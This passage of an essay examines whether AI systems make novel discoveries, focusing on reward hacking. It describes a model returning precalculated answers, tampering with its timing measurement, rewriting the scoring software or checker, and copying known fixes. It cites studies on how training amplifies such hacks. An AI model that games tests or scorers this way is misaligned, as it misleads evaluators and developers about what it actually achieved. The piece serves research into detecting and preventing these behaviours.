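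Earlier, in September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The company said the model found the solution in 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A proof checker could confirm that the proof is correct, but it couldn't determine who had the idea.

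### Improvements and conceptual leaps

Raileanu argues that current AI research agents improve on known methods but don't reliably make conceptual leaps. According to Air Street Press, she says agents working on open problems improve quickly at first and then stall, while human experts keep making progress. In MLGym, a test environment her team built for AI research, early agents improved their scores by adjusting settings and swapping network designs, but did not invent methods that an expert would adopt.

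Raileanu takes AlphaGo's move 37 to show what optimisation can do once someone has defined success. In science, though, deciding what counts as progress is much of the work. Nobody in the 1800s could have reached the personal computer by improving the abacus, because early electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals. Her reasoning is close to Lehman and Stanley's argument for novelty search, which she cites.

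The evidence from program search mostly supports her. The organisers of the graphics contest recognised TTT-Discover's strategy from human solutions, and Georgiev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AlphaEvolve. But it is not always clear whether a result is an improvement or a leap. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's complicated Nikodym sets led Tao to a simpler and better construction, which will appear in a separate paper. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, if correct, would also be hard to dismiss as an adjustment to known methods until experts have read it closely.

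Raileanu proposes rewarding novelty, diversity and interest as well as performance, and training agents on a wide range of research tasks. She suggests using a language model to judge what people would find interesting, but calls this a stopgap. Such a judge could share other reward models' bias towards familiar ideas, and might give low scores to the unusual ideas it was meant to protect.

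## Reward hacking in frontier systems

AlphaEvolve produced irregular functions that exploited errors in a numerical judge. They were useless as mathematics, but the researchers hadn't expected them. Such reward hacks are evidence about novelty because designers can't have deliberately written a solution into the judge if they didn't foresee it. This greatly weakens Deutsch's doubt about where the knowledge came from. But the hack also shows that the judge did not accurately measure what its designers wanted.

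### Unforeseen solutions in games and simulations

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use artificial evolution to produce programs, robots and simulated creatures. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes similar cases from reinforcement learning, including the Lego case below. The other two cases below come from Lehman and colleagues.

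| Task | What the score measured | What the search found | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking Lego blocks | Height of the red block's bottom face | Flipping the red block over | The red block on top of a blue one |
| Repairing a sorting program | Whether the output was in order | Always returning an empty list | A program that sorts |
| Playing the video game Q*bert | Points | A bug that stops the game from advancing while points pile up | Skilful play |

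The Q*bert bug is the best evidence here that selection can find something nobody knew. Exploiting it raised the record for a computer player from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of the bug after decades of play. The network that exploited it received only the pixels on the screen, so it can't have learned the trick from a written description. The same algorithm exploited a bug that people already knew about, because selection rewarded points regardless of whether the method was original.

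The empty list is less impressive, since a very simple program can return one. The testers probably overlooked this possibility because they had human programmers in mind. Lehman and colleagues define surprise by what the experimenter expected, so a surprising solution may have been easy to find. They also note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. A search that finds many hacks may therefore still be unable to find the difficult solution its designers wanted.

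Some unforeseen solutions are exactly what the designers asked for. In one experiment, researchers searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for each combination of how often its feet touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without using its feet, but the search found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block and AlphaGo's move 37 on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to separate unwanted solutions from wanted ones. Whether people wanted a solution affects its value, but not how the search found it.

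### Observations of recent language models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes reward hacking by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in detail. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with the measurement of its own running time.

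An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and did so in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

Earlier agents could not have known they were hacking. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles hitting the same bonus targets, and METR points out that this agent had no general knowledge of what people meant by a race. By contrast, o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked it whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention.

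Telling o3 not to cheat did not stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for another task, with 20 runs per prompt. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. Twenty runs are too few to show whether the last request increased hacking. But o3 could recognise an unintended solution and still propose one, so explaining the goal more clearly may not be enough if the score still rewards something else.

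METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The 71-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the attempts to cheat left no data for several of the long tasks.

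The gap between 11 and 270 hours comes entirely from what METR counts as a solution. Crediting every high score would have shown a large gain in ability, much of it from solutions nobody wanted. METR also reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

According to Rogero's summary of a 2025 Anthropic study, learning to reward hack during training sharply increased a model's other unintended behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

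Anthropic's study is weak evidence that training can produce new hacks, because the researchers told the model about them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which uses a similar design, reports that Anthropic's model received hints in its prompt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also follows Anthropic's study, and either describes the loopholes in the prompt or first trains the model on artificial documents about the testing environment.

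### Whether the hacks are new

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two explanations for hacking in a trained model. Either the model hacked before reinforcement learning and the training failed to correct it, or the training created new hacking. Training may also have made a previously rare hack more common.

Some hacks involve very little invention. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi says that coding agents often obtain a published fix for the software they are supposed to repair. Rogero cites a review by the software company Cursor of Claude Opus 4.8's work on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions were known answers that Opus had looked up rather than worked out itself.

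An unforeseen hack can also be a behaviour that was always easy to produce. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. It scored answers higher when they mentioned creatures such as goblins, so the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI had not intended this, but any language model can write about goblins, so training almost certainly sharpened an existing behaviour.

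The hacks METR found in o3 took more skill. In some of them, o3 replaced part of the scoring software while the software was running. Programmers often replace parts of a running program during testing, so o3's training data almost certainly described the general technique. But o3 had to adapt the technique to METR's scorer, and the result may have been new. If so, o3 may have devised it while reading the scorer rather than during training.

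Other behaviour looks more like a habit from training. In one programming task, o3 often tried to read answers that weren't available. METR suspects that the model learned to do this by hacking in training. Rogero also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that o3 increasingly favoured satisfying a grading algorithm over following human instructions as training progressed. A model that generally tends to look for what a grader accepts could hack an unfamiliar test in a way it never used in training.

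### How training finds a hack

Small experiments can distinguish between what a model learns from examples and what it finds during reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a Countdown puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. The models could change both files. Of eight models trained by GRPO without any examples of hacking, two learned to hack. One, with 3 billion parameters, changed the target number to one it could reach.

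The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which around 1.2% were hacks. After GRPO, one 7-billion-parameter model hacked in up to 96% of its answers. It almost always changed the checking program to accept any answer, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever hacked.

A few examples can therefore give training a specific hack to amplify. The 3-billion-parameter model shows that such examples aren't always necessary, although its pretraining may have included similar tricks. Khalifa and colleagues compared hacks from two different models, so the examples may not be the only reason the hacks differed. The researchers built the loopholes themselves, so neither hack was new to them.

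Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict the first loophole that training would exploit. Their judge was a language model that sometimes accepted meaningless answers, such as a single opening bracket. For each of 14 known patterns, they calculated

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

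With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and passes half the time has an exposure of about 2.6. A pattern that makes up 0.5% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so the model should learn to exploit the first pattern sooner even though the judge accepts it less often. In all 12 main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

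Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data to get these results. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of them, or about one in 9,200. In control runs without the added patterns, the model exploited none of them within 300 training steps. This supports the view that training amplifies hacks the model already samples. But the patterns were short and the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model trained for longer would put together a hack with many steps.

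Other results also suggest that training misses hacks that are too rare. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built biases into a judge and found that models did not exploit them in two of the settings tested. The paper suggests that the behaviour needed to exploit them was too rare. At Xiaomi, a search for loopholes found many that the company had not seen its models use in training.

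A model that rarely hacks at the start of training can still soon hack often. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how long it took until at least half of the answers were hacks in 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems. Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner, and the timing changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. Lyu and colleagues found a closer link between exposure and timing, but they kept most of the training settings the same.

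Hard problems make hacking more likely. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write programs for graphics processors and found that a smaller model often copied its reference program. If every genuine attempt fails, the hack is the only answer with a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues found that models exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted hack received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones. If the judge is flawed, training on an open problem is therefore likely to reinforce a hack before the model finds a real solution.

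### What finished systems cannot show

Outsiders usually can't tell whether training created a hack, or any other solution, because they have neither the base model nor its training data. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so its hacking there is indirect evidence of what it learned in training. The hacking rate also depends on the task and the prompt.

Recent models differ widely in how often they hack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan on 25 test scenarios. The hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments independently. A low rate could mean that a model never learned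 to hack or that its developer later trained it not to, and these results don't show which.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests about 80% of the time by the end of reinforcement learning. A baseline model attempted to hack close to 0% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether the hack was outside the model's effective support before training, because a model that hacks once in 1,000 attempts also has a rate close to 0%.

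*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two public models in which DeepSeek-V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. At a rate of 0.6%, a model has a 99.8% chance of hacking at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, so the difference could be due to sharpening. But the overall rates don't show whether the two models used the same hacks on the same tasks. The comparison also doesn't directly measure one model before and after reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model, not from the finished V3.

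New hacks are becoming harder to identify because later models can learn from accounts of earlier hacks. In June 2025, METR published o3's method of finding a precalculated answer. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a similar hack by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was supposed to write a scheduling algorithm. Its program searched the running software for the scorer's functions and tried to use them to choose the best candidate. Gemini may have discovered this method independently or learned it from a description. Xiaomi added training examples based on MiMo's earlier hacks to discourage them, so a later version could repeat one without having discovered it.
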